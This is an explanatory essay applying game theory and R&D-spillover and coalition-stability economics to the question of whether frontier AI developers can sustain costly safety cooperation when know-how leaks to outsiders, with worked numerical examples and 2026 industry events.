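# Cooperation on safety among AI developers when know-how leaks to outsiders

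## Safety cooperation, leaks of know-how and the basic terms

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete hard, but in recent years some of them have also begun to cooperate on safety. This cooperation takes time and money. Companies that have promised nothing can learn a good deal from the participants. Can rivals keep up an expensive safety agreement when outsiders learn from them and owe nothing in return?

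Economists have asked similar questions about research consortia and cartels in older industries, and their terms apply to AI developers too. A consortium is a group of firms that agree on some conduct, here safety practices, while still competing in the market. An outsider is a firm that competes with the members but has not joined.

### The developers and their forms of cooperation

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The United States has only a few. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia, whose main business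 is AI chips. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the general mood among their leaders.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk all said within days of one another that AI development needs to slow down, which was unusual.

AI developers can cooperate on safety in several ways. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share threat information, such as reports of attacks on their models and of flaws in them, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. In cross-testing, one company probes a competitor's model for faults. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding deal to do this, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Companies can also adopt common thresholds, which are levels of capability at which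 a model would pose a severe risk and so need new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' published policies and lists such thresholds among their shared elements. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In the current example, Anthropic acted alone, delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to an announcement by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

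### The prisoner's dilemma, with and without an outsider

In this example, two firms, A and B, can each be careful or rush. A careful firm tests thoroughly and holds a model back when the tests go badly. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first, which include each firm's expected losses from accidents.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

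If firm B is careful, firm A earns 6 by being careful too and 8 by rushing, because it reaches customers first. If B rushes, A earns 1 by being careful and 3 by rushing. Either way, A earns 2 more by rushing. B reasons the same way, so both rush and earn 3, when both could have earned 6 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable contract with a fine of more than 2 for rushing solves it, because each firm then does better by being careful, whatever the other does.

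Many people inside the industry see their position this way. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition by July 2026 for an international slowdown in AI development, and they acknowledged that no company could slow down alone. American companies and policymakers also feared that a slowdown at home would give the lead to China, where open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) were closing the gap.

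That fear concerns a firm missing from the table, C, which has signed nothing and never slows down. If A or B rushes, C earns 2. If both are careful, C attracts customers who would rather not wait and uses what A and B have learned. Suppose C takes 2 from each of them this way. The table now lists C's payoff third in each cell.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4, 6 | 1, 8, 2 |
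| A rushes | 8, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |

Mutual care is still better for A and B than a general rush, but only by 1, down from 3. The temptation to cheat has also grown. A firm that rushes while its partner takes care now gets 8 instead of 4, so the fine has to exceed 4. A fine in a contract between A and B does not apply to C, which earns more than either of them and pays for none of the care.

If C took more than 3 from each, A and B would both do better if they both rushed than if they were both careful. Monitoring would not help then, because the two firms would no longer want the agreement. The public could also lose, because if C builds a comparable model without the safeguards, the accident that A and B tried to avoid may happen anyway. These numbers are invented, so how much real outsiders take has to be measured.

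### Capability know-how and safety know-how

C gains partly because A and B have slowed down and partly because it learns from them. Economists call the second gain a knowledge spillover, which is a benefit that one firm gets from another's research without paying for it.

Whether a spillover hurts the firm that did the research depends on what the knowledge is about. Capability know-how, such as a cheaper way to train, helps a firm build a stronger model, so a leak helps a rival compete. Safety know-how, such as a better filter for requests about weapons, helps a firm make a model less dangerous. A competitor that copies the filter becomes safer, and the inventor loses little. The inventor may even gain, since a disaster at one AI company would probably make the public angry at all of them.

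Anthropic's strategy relies partly on spillovers of the second kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how other companies can adopt technical safety innovations once someone has published them. He also admits that a company has more influence on the others when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field.

The same document can carry both kinds of know-how. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information on flaws in models, threats to them and "capabilities of concern". *FMF Information Sharing* defines the last of these as capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. A company's warning that its new model can break into a corporate network unaided, for example, is useful only if it describes the tasks, the tools the model had and the prompting that brought out the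 ability. A safety team at another company can then check its own model for the same danger, but an engineer there can also learn that the ability is within reach and part of how to produce it. Test sets also have both uses, since a developer can use a collection of graded hacking problems to measure a dangerous skill or to train a model in it.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a related obstacle to joint research, which is that ideas, results, datasets and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans and technical infrastructure.

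Some safety know-how is also dangerous. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Such a collection improves safety only while it stays with people who intend to fix the weaknesses, and the Forum considers some of its material too sensitive to publish.

### Spillover, leakage and stability

Know-how can pass between members or from members to outsiders. The spillover rate, β, is used here for the share of one member's research result that another member gets without paying for it. If A finds a way to save $10 million on a training run, and B learns enough of the method to save $4 million on an identical run, β is 0.4. The leakage rate, σ, is the share of the benefit of the members' effort that reaches outsiders. In the example with C, mutual care would be worth 3 to each member, or 6 in all, if nobody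 else shared in it. C gets 4 of the 6, so σ is two-thirds. Both rates run from 0 to 1.

Members can push β towards 1 by pooling their results. They have much less control over σ, because employees change jobs, researchers publish, and outsiders can train their own models on the outputs of a member's model (distillation). The two rates may also move together, because a result that five companies hold can leak from any of them.

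A consortium is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. In the example, C earns 6 as an outsider and stays out unless it would earn more as a member. If it stays out, the consortium is externally stable, which is undesirable if the goal is for C to be careful too. Internal stability depends on how the remaining firm responds when the other leaves. If B would respond to A's departure by rushing as well, A's payoff would fall from 4 to 3, so A has reason to stay. If B would stay careful, A would earn 8 by leaving, and the consortium would break up.

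### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Most industries sell reasonably safe products without a pact among competitors because customers, liability law and regulation push companies toward safety. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that all three forces are weaker in AI, which could put developers in a prisoner's dilemma. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and developers and regulators have trouble measuring it too. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Good rules would require a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move to another country to avoid them.

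Careful development takes time and money, and the authors assume that finishing first in the race is worth more than finishing second. A company that cuts safety spending to go faster improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. Once all have done so, their places are roughly what they would have been anyway, but their systems are riskier. This is a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting.

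One objection is that drug companies also profit from being early but have not raced one another to the bottom on safety. The authors think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of a safety failure than AI companies do. If so, the problem in AI can be fixed. The authors also use "cooperation" in a narrow sense. Companies can still compete in research as long as they all maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety.

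They write the choice as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability, in one firm's eyes, that the other will cooperate. The firm's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. It should cooperate when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

Five factors that favour cooperation follow from this.

| Factor | What makes cooperation likelier | Value in the two-firm example |
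|---|---|---|
| High trust | The firm thinks it more probable that the other will cooperate | *p* |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | *a* = 6 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | *b* = 1 |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone pays less | *c* = 8 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | *d* = 3 |

With these numbers, the left side is 1 + 5*p* and the right side is 3 + 5*p*, so even a firm that is certain of its partner does better by rushing. Trust can make cooperation the better choice only if some payoff changes. Suppose customers shun a company that cut corners while its competitor took care, so that *c* falls from 8 to 5. Cooperation is then better when *p* exceeds two-thirds.

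If C is included again, *a* drops from 6 to 4. No level of trust is then enough, and *c* has to fall to 3 to restore the two-thirds threshold. To keep that threshold, the reward for cheating must fall by as much as an outsider reduces the payoff from mutual restraint.

Spillovers between members can help cooperation. If A rushes and B can copy part of what it discovers, A gains less from its lead and B loses less by having been careful. This lowers *c* and raises *b*. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that in markets generally, latecomers can free-ride on the front-runner's research, and that companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed where being first is worth little.

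But they also expect close competitors to find cooperation harder, and know-how that flows freely keeps competitors close. Developers are already close. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei puts the usual gap between American developers at a few months at most, and says that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Yet ABC News reported in September 2026 that competition at home and abroad and the pursuit of profit still stood in the way of slowing down, even though industry leaders agreed on the need for it. This suggests that even short leads still matter to developers.

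## How leaks change the incentive to do research jointly

When research results leak, a firm earns less from its own research but may gain more from setting research budgets jointly with its competitors. Much of the economics on this question starts from the model in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In that model, research lowers production costs, so the model fits capability know-how better than safety know-how.

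### The model step by step

Firms 1 and 2 make the same product, in quantities q₁ and q₂. The price is a − b(q₁ + q₂), so it falls as they produce more. Before any research, each unit costs A to make. If firm 1 does an amount of research x₁, its own unit cost falls by x₁ and its competitor's falls by βx₁, where β is the spillover rate. Firm 2's research has the same effects in reverse, so firm 1's unit cost is

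A − x₁ − βx₂.

An amount of research x costs γx²/2, so doubling the research quadruples its cost. This is how the model represents diminishing returns. The firms first choose how much research to do. Each then sees the other's choice and decides how much to produce.

Economists solve such a game from the end. Once costs are fixed, each firm picks its most profitable output, given the output of the other. The result for firm 1 is

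q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b.

In this type of competition, a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its competitor's, and in the opposite direction. Each unit of firm 1's research lowers its own cost by 1 and firm 2's by β, which gives the factor 2 − β in firm 1's output. Each unit of firm 2's research lowers firm 1's cost by β and its own by 1, which gives the factor 2β − 1.

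Firm 1's profit is bq₁² − γx₁²/2. If it decides alone, it adds research until the last bit costs as much as it brings in:

2(2 − β)[(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 9b = γx₁.

The firms are identical, so both do the same amount x, and solving for it gives

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)).

Now suppose that the firms choose research to maximise their combined profit, but still compete in output. Firm 1's research then also counts for what it does to firm 2's profit, which is proportional to 2β − 1. Adding this to 2 − β gives 1 + β, and the solution becomes

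x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²).

### Why the threshold is one half

Firms do more research jointly than separately only if 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, that is, if β is above 1/2. Below that value, one firm's research hurts the other, because the sales it takes away outweigh the know-how it passes on. Firms that maximise their combined profit take this harm into account and do less research than they would separately. Above 1/2, research helps the competitor on balance, so they do more.

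With a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2, separate research at β = 0.2 is 10 × 1.8 / (9 − 1.8 × 1.2), or 2.63. The other figures are calculated the same way.

| β | Research decided | Research per firm | Total output | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | separately | 2.63 | 8.77 | 12.31 |
| 0.2 | jointly | 1.59 | 7.94 | 13.23 |
| 0.8 | separately | 1.75 | 8.77 | 16.16 |
| 0.8 | jointly | 3.13 | 10.42 | 17.36 |

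Both firms earn more by deciding jointly, even at β = 0.2, where the agreement cuts research and customers get less at a higher price. So competitors' desire for a research agreement does not show that it will lead to more research. There is also a danger that they will go on to fix output together. At β = 0.8, fixing output would raise research further, to 3.78 per firm, but reduce total output to 8.40, less than with no cooperation.

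The threshold depends on how closely the firms compete. *Strategic R&D cooperatives* (Hinloopen, 1998) extends the model to products that differ, with a parameter θ that runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. If firms compete by choosing quantities, the threshold is θ/2, however many firms there are. If two firms compete on price, it is θ/(2 − θ²). For fairly similar products, with θ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.40 under quantity competition and 0.59 under price competition. Under price competition, it approaches 1 as the products become identical. Two AI developers that sell near-substitutes and undercut each other would therefore need a very high spillover rate before joint budgets increased their capability research.

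Laboratory experiments by Suetens (2005), which Goeree and Hinloopen (2005) describe in *Cooperation in the Classroom*, give some support to the basic result. Coordination lowered research spending when nothing spilled over and raised it when everything did.

### Pooling the results

In the 1988 model, firms in an R&D cartel set research spending jointly but do not pool the results, so the spillover rate β stays the same. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) acknowledged that spillovers are higher between members of an agreement than between firms that do not cooperate.

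In *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) treated pooling research results and setting research budgets jointly as separate choices. They found that when firms in a research joint venture pool results but set their own budgets, they make less technical progress and charge higher prices than firms that do research independently. When they also set budgets jointly, the combined gain to firms and consumers is the highest of all the arrangements compared, at least if firms compete on quantity.

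Goeree and Hinloopen worked out a teaching example with two firms. The price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 25 before research. Research lowers a firm's unit cost by the square root of the research spending that benefits it. That spending is only the firm's own if results stay private, and both firms' combined if they pool results.

| Results | Budgets | Spending per firm | Cut in unit cost | Profit per firm | Total gain to firms and consumers |
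|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Separate | 18.4 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 128.6 |
| Private | Joint | 3.5 | 1.9 | 28.1 | 119.5 |
| Pooled | Separate | 1.8 | 1.9 | 29.9 | 123.1 |
| Pooled | Joint | 9.2 | 4.3 | 32.1 | 146.9 |

When firms pool their results but set their budgets separately, spending falls by about nine-tenths, because each firm can use whatever the other pays for. If they also set their budgets jointly, they achieve the same cost reduction as independent firms for half the money, since they no longer pay twice for the same discovery. A consortium can therefore spend less without making less progress.

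When students in Amsterdam played the game, average spending was 13.3, 11.6, 6.9 and 18.4, in the order of the table. All four averages differed significantly from the predictions, but pooling with separate budgets again produced the least research, and adding joint budgets raised it greatly. If AI developers agreed to exchange capability findings but each still set its own budget, the agreement would discourage research in the same way.

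### Amir's objection

The two models also differ in what leaks. In the 1988 model, a firm receives a share of its competitor's results, while in the model of Kamien and colleagues it benefits as if it had received a share of its competitor's research spending. Amir argued in a 1998 working paper, *Modelling Imperfectly Appropriable R&D via Spillovers*, that the 1988 model is invalid when spillovers are large, and concluded in the published version (2000) that the two models are fundamentally different.

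If γ = 2, an amount of research x costs x², so a budget of 16 gives one laboratory a cost reduction of 4. If the budget is split between two independent laboratories, each produces a reduction of 2.83. With β at 0.8, each also receives 80% of the other's result, for a total of 5.09. Two half-funded laboratories that learn from each other only through leaks therefore outperform one with all the money. In *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D*, Amir, Jin and Troege proposed as a test that a given budget should always achieve more in one laboratory than in two. Spillovers of results generally fail this test when research has diminishing returns, while spillovers of spending broadly pass it. In the same example, if 80% of spending spilled over instead, each laboratory would benefit from 8 + 6.4 of spending and get a reduction of 3.79, the square root of that sum, which is less than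 4.

The threshold still holds when the objection is taken into account. With the formulas that Goeree and Hinloopen give for their case, research cuts unit cost by 15(2 − β)/(7 + β) if firms decide separately and by 15(1 + β)/(8 − β) if they decide jointly. The joint cut is larger only when β exceeds 1/2, as before. But the models give different results for pooling. Going from fully private to fully pooled results, with separate budgets, more than halves the cost reduction in the classroom case. In the 1988 model, with the earlier numbers, the reduction is 2.86 either way. Hinloopen doubted that Amir's critique leads to fundamentally different results, and that seems right for the threshold, but the large gains from joint research at high β are less trustworthy.

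### When learning from others takes research of one's own

In both models, a firm learns from its competitor without effort. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued that a firm must do its own research to understand and use what others discover, an ability they called absorptive capacity. For example, a laboratory with no experience of large training runs may gain little from a competitor's notes on how to stabilise one.

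Kamien and Zang (2000) put this into a formula, which Leahy and Neary (2007) compare with others in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*. If a firm does x of research and its competitor does X, the amount of the competitor's research that it can use is

(1 − δ) · x^δ · X^(1 − δ),

where δ, from 0 to 1, is the difficulty of absorbing it. At δ = 0 the firm can use everything, and at δ = 1 nothing. Leahy and Neary define the effective spillover as the benefit of a little more research by the competitor, divided by the benefit of a little more research by the firm itself. For two identical firms it works out as

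β(1 − δ)² / (1 + βδ(1 − δ)).

With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the effective spillover is 0.45, below the threshold of 1/2. Joint budgets would now reduce research, even though know-how leaks as freely as before. Even with full pooling (β = 1), the effective spillover falls below 1/2 once δ exceeds about 0.23. Leahy and Neary conclude that costly absorption weakens the case for joint research, even where members share all their information.

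Cohen and Levinthal expected absorptive capacity to encourage research, because a firm that does more research also learns more from others. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, pointed out that the competitor learns more too, which discourages research. In his model, absorptive capacity encourages research on balance only when the market is small or a firm's own research does little for its ability to learn. He also found that the threshold for joint research, measured as the share of the competitor's results that a firm actually takes in, rises from 0.5 to about 0.62.

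### When firms choose how much to reveal

Firms have some control over the spillover rate, β. For instance, they decide where to put their laboratories and which researchers may speak at conferences. Katsoulacos and Ulph (1998) and Amir, Evstigneev and Wooders (2003) therefore let firms choose the rate in their models. Poyago-Theotoky (1999) let two firms set it after they had done their research. Atallah (2000), in *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures*, reports that Poyago-Theotoky found that cooperating firms choose the highest possible rate and other firms choose the lowest.

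Once a firm has paid for its research, sharing the results only strengthens its competitor, so a firm acting alone keeps them secret. Yet secrecy can leave both firms worse off. With the numbers used for the 1988 model, two firms that decide separately earn 10.20 each when nothing leaks (β = 0) and 16.16 each at β = 0.8. Firms that set their research budgets jointly don't face this conflict, and their profit rises steadily from 12.50 at β = 0 to 20 when everything leaks (β = 1). Hinloopen showed more generally that members of an R&D cartel always want to share as much as they can.

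In Atallah's model, the more that members of a research consortium tell one another, the more leaks to other firms. If sharing itself costs nothing, members generally share everything while leakage is low, and nothing once outsiders gain enough to hurt the members' competitive position. More leakage also makes members spend less on research. A consortium could therefore seem to be working well while leakage grew, then suddenly stop sharing.

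### What changes when the research is about safety

Some safety work fits the 1988 model without changes. A cheaper filter for dangerous requests lowers the cost of running an AI model, and x can stand for that saving. Much other safety research lowers the chance of an accident, which would hurt competitors too. For this research, x has to stand for the reduction in risk.

Suppose that x units of safety research by firm 1 lower the expected damage from its own accidents by x and from firm 2's by βx. Each firm bears the cost of its own accidents plus a fraction s of the cost of the other's. Research costs x²/2, and safety does not affect sales. Each unit of firm 1's research is then worth 1 + sβ to firm 1 and β + s to firm 2. Each firm does 1 + sβ of research if the firms decide separately, and (1 + β)(1 + s) if they decide jointly.

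If s is 0.5, raising β from 0.2 to 0.8 increases separate research from 1.1 to 1.4 and joint research from 1.8 to 2.7. Joint research is higher for any β above zero because no firm's safety research takes sales from another. Hinloopen's formula gives the same result, since the threshold θ/2 falls to zero when firms are not competing. Leaks also lead a firm to do more safety research in its own interest, because the know-how that leaks protects it from its competitor's accidents.

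Deciding jointly therefore still increases research when each firm's research helps the other, as in the 1988 model, but the model's threshold of one half no longer applies. The warning about pooling with separate budgets is also much weaker here. If safety research has diminishing returns, each firm may spend less once it can use the other's findings, but under these assumptions neither ends up less safe. Absorptive capacity still matters, since a company without a competent safety team will struggle to use what another publishes.

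Two of these assumptions could easily fail. If customers pay more for safer models, a leak reduces the inventor's sales, and the threshold is again above zero. A firm may also understand a safeguard and still not install it, because safeguards can slow a model down or annoy its users, whereas a cheaper production method raises profits. For safety, β should therefore count only the know-how the other firm uses, which may be much less than what it has. The calculation doesn't cover pacing, because a firm that delays a model gives up sales without producing any know-how that could spill over.

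In the basic model, two firms make up the whole industry, so there are no outsiders. Both carry out the research they agreed on, although each could earn more by departing from the plan. To prevent such departures in the classroom version, an assistant collects the decision sheets while the two players still sit together. Real agreements seldom cover a whole industry, and Atallah cites a review of 27 cooperative research agreements in which none did.

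The model also assumes that know-how flows equally in both directions. *The Strategic Timing of R&D Agreements* (Marini, Petit and Sestini, 2011) studies what happens when it leaks mainly from a firm that invests early to one that waits. Waiting then becomes so profitable that an agreement is hard to sustain unless the firms delay their joint investment. A leading AI developer whose methods soon reach its followers may have similar trouble getting them to share the cost of research.

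## Which firms join a consortium and which stay outside

When an agreement need not cover the whole industry, each firm decides whether to join by comparing what it would earn as a member with what it could earn outside. Economists first worked out this comparison for price cartels.

### The test for a stable group

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and set the price. The other firms take that price as given and sell as much as they want. Members hold back output to keep the price up. Outsiders get the same price without holding back, so they always earn more than members. It might seem that every member would then leave, but a departure shrinks the cartel and lowers the price, for the leaver too.

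Let M(k) be the profit of a member of a cartel of k firms, and O(k) the profit of an outsider beside it. Internal stability then requires

M(k) ≥ O(k − 1),

and external stability requires

O(k) ≥ M(k + 1),

because a departure shrinks the cartel by one firm and an arrival enlarges it by one.

In the paper's example, n firms face a total demand of n(1 − p) at price p, and producing q costs a firm q²/2. The profits for ten firms, multiplied by 1,000, are as follows.

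| Firms in the cartel | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 125.0 |
| 2 | 126.3 | 127.5 |
| 3 | 127.9 | 130.8 |
| 4 | 130.2 | 135.6 |
| 10 | 166.7 | – |

In this example, a cartel of three is stable because leaving would cut a member's profit from 127.9 to 127.5, and joining would cut an outsider's profit from 130.8 to 130.2. Three is the only stable size whenever the industry has at least four firms. A cartel of three out of ten firms raises the price from 0.50 to only 0.51, while a cartel of all ten would raise it to 0.67.

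d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some stable size always exists when the number of firms is finite. Start with one firm and let outsiders join one at a time. As long as the next firm gains by joining, it has no reason to leave again, and the process ends when nobody else wants to join or nobody is left. If there are so many firms that a single departure doesn't move the price, no cartel is stable.

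### A worked example for safety

The same test works for safety agreements. The example below is invented and modeled on those in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), which is about treaties that no third party can enforce.

Each unit of a member's safety effort is worth b to every member, including the one that makes it, and σb to each outsider, where σ is the leakage rate. An effort of q costs cq²/2. In a group of k firms, one more unit of effort is worth kb to the members together, so they agree on

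q = kb/c.

Each member then gets k × b × kb/c from the group's effort and pays k²b²/2c for its own, which leaves k²b²/2c. An outsider only considers itself. It chooses an effort of b/c, which brings it b²/2c after costs, and it also receives what leaks. Beside a group of k − 1, it earns

(b²/c)(σ(k − 1)² + 1/2).

A member stays if k²/2 is at least σ(k − 1)² + 1/2, which simplifies to

σ ≤ (k + 1) / (2(k − 1)).

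The table gives the largest group that meets this condition, with profits in units of b²/c.

| Leakage rate (σ) | Largest stable group | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 18.0 | 25.7 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 60.5 | 73.1 |
| 0.5 or less | No limit | – | – |

The consortium's size changes a lot with leakage between 0.5 and 0.7, but hardly at all above 0.8. It doesn't depend on b or c. If safety work became twice as valuable, members would do more of it, but no additional firms would join, because free-riding would also become twice as valuable.

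A small group can produce much less total effort than one that includes every firm. With ten firms and a leakage rate of 0.8, four members do 4 units of effort each and six outsiders do 1 each, for a total of 22. The total would be 10 without any agreement and 100 with all ten firms in the group. Barrett similarly found that self-enforcing treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. But in *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998), the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three on some problems to at least 200 on others.

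### What a departing member expects

The test assumes that the remaining members stay together and choose the effort that suits a smaller group. *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2014) compares this with the assumption that they split up and act alone. Under that second assumption, a firm that left in the safety example would earn only 0.5, so a group of any size would be stable. An agreement could try to force such a split with a clause that ends it as soon as anyone leaves, but the remaining firms would want to renegotiate. If one firm left a group of ten, the other nine would earn 40.5 each by staying together and 0.5 each by splitting up.

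Another objection to the test, which Currarini and Marini report, is that several firms might leave together. This doesn't matter in the safety example, because if one firm would lose by leaving, so would any larger number, even if they formed their own group.

Whether firms look ahead matters more. With a leakage rate of 0.8, a member of a group of six earns 18 and would earn 20.5 immediately after leaving. But the remaining group of five would be unstable, so another firm would leave too, and the first would then earn 13.3 outside a group of four. A firm that foresees this stays. The same reasoning keeps a group of eight together, but not a group of ten.

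*Equilibrium analysis and coalition stability in R&D cooperation with spillovers* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) models cost-cutting research by firms that look ahead and by short-sighted firms, which consider only their next move. In markets of three or four firms, an R&D cartel of all the firms was stable if they looked ahead, but not always if they were short-sighted. A research joint venture of all the firms was never stable if they were short-sighted, and if they looked ahead it was stable only in a market of four. A handful of frontier developers that expect to deal with one another for years might therefore stay together where a model of short-sighted firms predicts a breakup, but foresight does not reliably produce an agreement among all of them.

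### Rivalry can reverse the problem

The safety example is simplified. The firms are identical, members keep their promises, and leakage stays the same as the group grows. Most importantly, the firms don't compete for customers, so an outsider gains know-how from members without taking their sales, and members lose no sales by being careful.

An agreement to pace model releases is more like a price cartel. When members hold back models, competing firms outside the agreement can sell more of theirs, which makes staying outside even more attractive. Joint research that lowers costs has the opposite effect, because members become stronger competitors and take sales from outsiders. More firms then want to join, but members may not let them in.

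Poyago-Theotoky (1995), in *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly*, analysed a venture whose members pool all their results, some of which leak to outsiders. Heumesser's (2008) review of this literature, *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS*, reports that members do more research and earn more than outsiders, although the difference in profit narrows as leakage increases. A new member adds research but also becomes a stronger competitor, so beyond a certain size, existing members lose by admitting another firm and refuse to do so. Poyago-Theotoky found that society would be best off if every firm took part, but that the venture is usually smaller.

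In Atallah's model, members choose how many firms to admit and how much to tell one another. His results for an industry of ten firms are as follows.

| Leakage rate | Members | Best number for society | What members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 6 | 8 or 9 | Everything |
| 0.4 | 6 | 9 | Everything |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 7 | 9 | Everything |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9 | Everything |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 10 | 10 | Everything |
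| 1 | 2 | 10 | Nothing |

Up to a leakage rate of 0.7, some outsiders would like to join and members keep them out. As leakage increases, the outsiders become strong competitors anyway, so members lose less by admitting them. Larger groups can also tolerate more leakage. With k members and m outsiders, members share everything as long as the leakage rate is below

(1 − 1/k)(1 + 1/m).

With two members and eight outsiders, the members share everything up to a leakage rate of 0.56. With five members and five outsiders, that limit rises to 0.96. With six members and four outsiders, the members share everything at any leakage rate, because they gain more from one another's results than they lose by helping competitors.

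When all know-how leaks, outsiders have no reason to join. The group shrinks to two firms, which share nothing and both do less research and earn less than outsiders. But long before that, while the group is still growing, members start cutting their research and outsiders increase theirs. A large membership is therefore poor evidence that a consortium is coping with leaks, and a fall in members' research spending would be a better early sign of trouble.

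Leakage has opposite effects in the two examples because members limit the group's size in Atallah's model, where they mostly refuse outsiders, while outsiders limit it in the safety example by refusing to join. AI developers that pooled capability research would probably have to be pushed to admit competitors. Developers that agreed on slower releases would have to give competitors a reason to join.

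In a three-firm model in *Endogenous Technology Sharing in R&D Intensive Industries* (2010), either the two most efficient firms share technology or all three do. If leading AI developers formed a similar group to share capability know-how, they would leave out the weaker developer, even though they might want it in a safety agreement.

### Several consortia and open doors

Outsiders can also form their own groups. Yi and Shin (2000), whose model Heumesser reviews, allowed any number of research groups, with results leaking equally to members and non-members. They compared open membership, where any firm can enter any group, with exclusive membership, where a firm needs the group's consent to enter. They calculated outcomes for up to nine firms, at spillover rates of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With five or more firms, a group of all firms was never an equilibrium under either rule.

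An earlier version, *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi, 1998), attributes this to free-riding. It also reports that exclusive membership leads to more concentrated groups and more research than open membership does.

In the safety example, suppose ten firms form several groups, and each group's effort leaks to all other firms at a rate of 0.8. If groups can refuse entry, sizes of four, four and two are stable. Each member of a group of four earns 24.0, and each firm in the pair earns 27.6. A firm that moved from a group of four to the pair would earn 24.5, but the pair's original members would also drop to 24.5, so they refuse. If groups had to accept any firm that wanted to join, the stable sizes would be four, three and three, and total effort would fall from 36 to 34. The pair free-rides, but by refusing entry it keeps other firms in the larger groups, where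 they put in more effort.

Several consortia can be much better than a single small one surrounded by lone firms, since one group of four produced a total effort of only 22. Similarly, in *Beyond Kyoto*, Carraro considers a climate treaty among all countries unlikely, even with transfers and linked issues, and thinks several regional agreements are the best that can be hoped for if countries look ahead. For AI, separate American and Chinese safety groups might be a more realistic goal than one worldwide group, though they would leave most of the possible gain unrealised.

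Open membership works better when outsiders want to join. *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) models a venture that lowers its members' costs and leaks nothing to outsiders. Outsiders always gain by joining a large venture, so open membership brings every firm in. Members that can restrict entry often do so to keep competitors' costs high. Requiring a consortium to accept all applicants therefore makes sense when pooled know-how stays inside, but it reduces cooperation in the Yi and Shin model, where know-how leaks.

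Broad membership might also mean less cooperation on each project. *Size of RJVs and Degree of Cooperation in Product Development* (Bourreau, Doğan and Manant, 2010) reports simulations in which larger research joint ventures jointly developed fewer parts of a product on average when either the venture's size or the extent of cooperation was fixed in advance, but more when firms chose both.

### Paying firms to join

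In both kinds of model, payments from the firms that would benefit from a larger group fail as a general way to get the others to accept it, even when all firms together would gain.

An outsider that members are keeping out could offer them an entrance fee, but Yi shows that the fee may not be enough. In Yi's example, the price equals a constant a minus total output, and a firm's unit cost is c₀ minus the number of firms in its venture. With ten firms and a − c₀ = 100, each member of a venture of nine earns 113.1 and the outsider earns 7.0. If the outsider joins, all ten earn 100. The newcomer gains about 93, but the other nine lose about 118 between them, so it can't compensate them. Part of the gain from lower costs goes to customers, because total output rises and the price falls.

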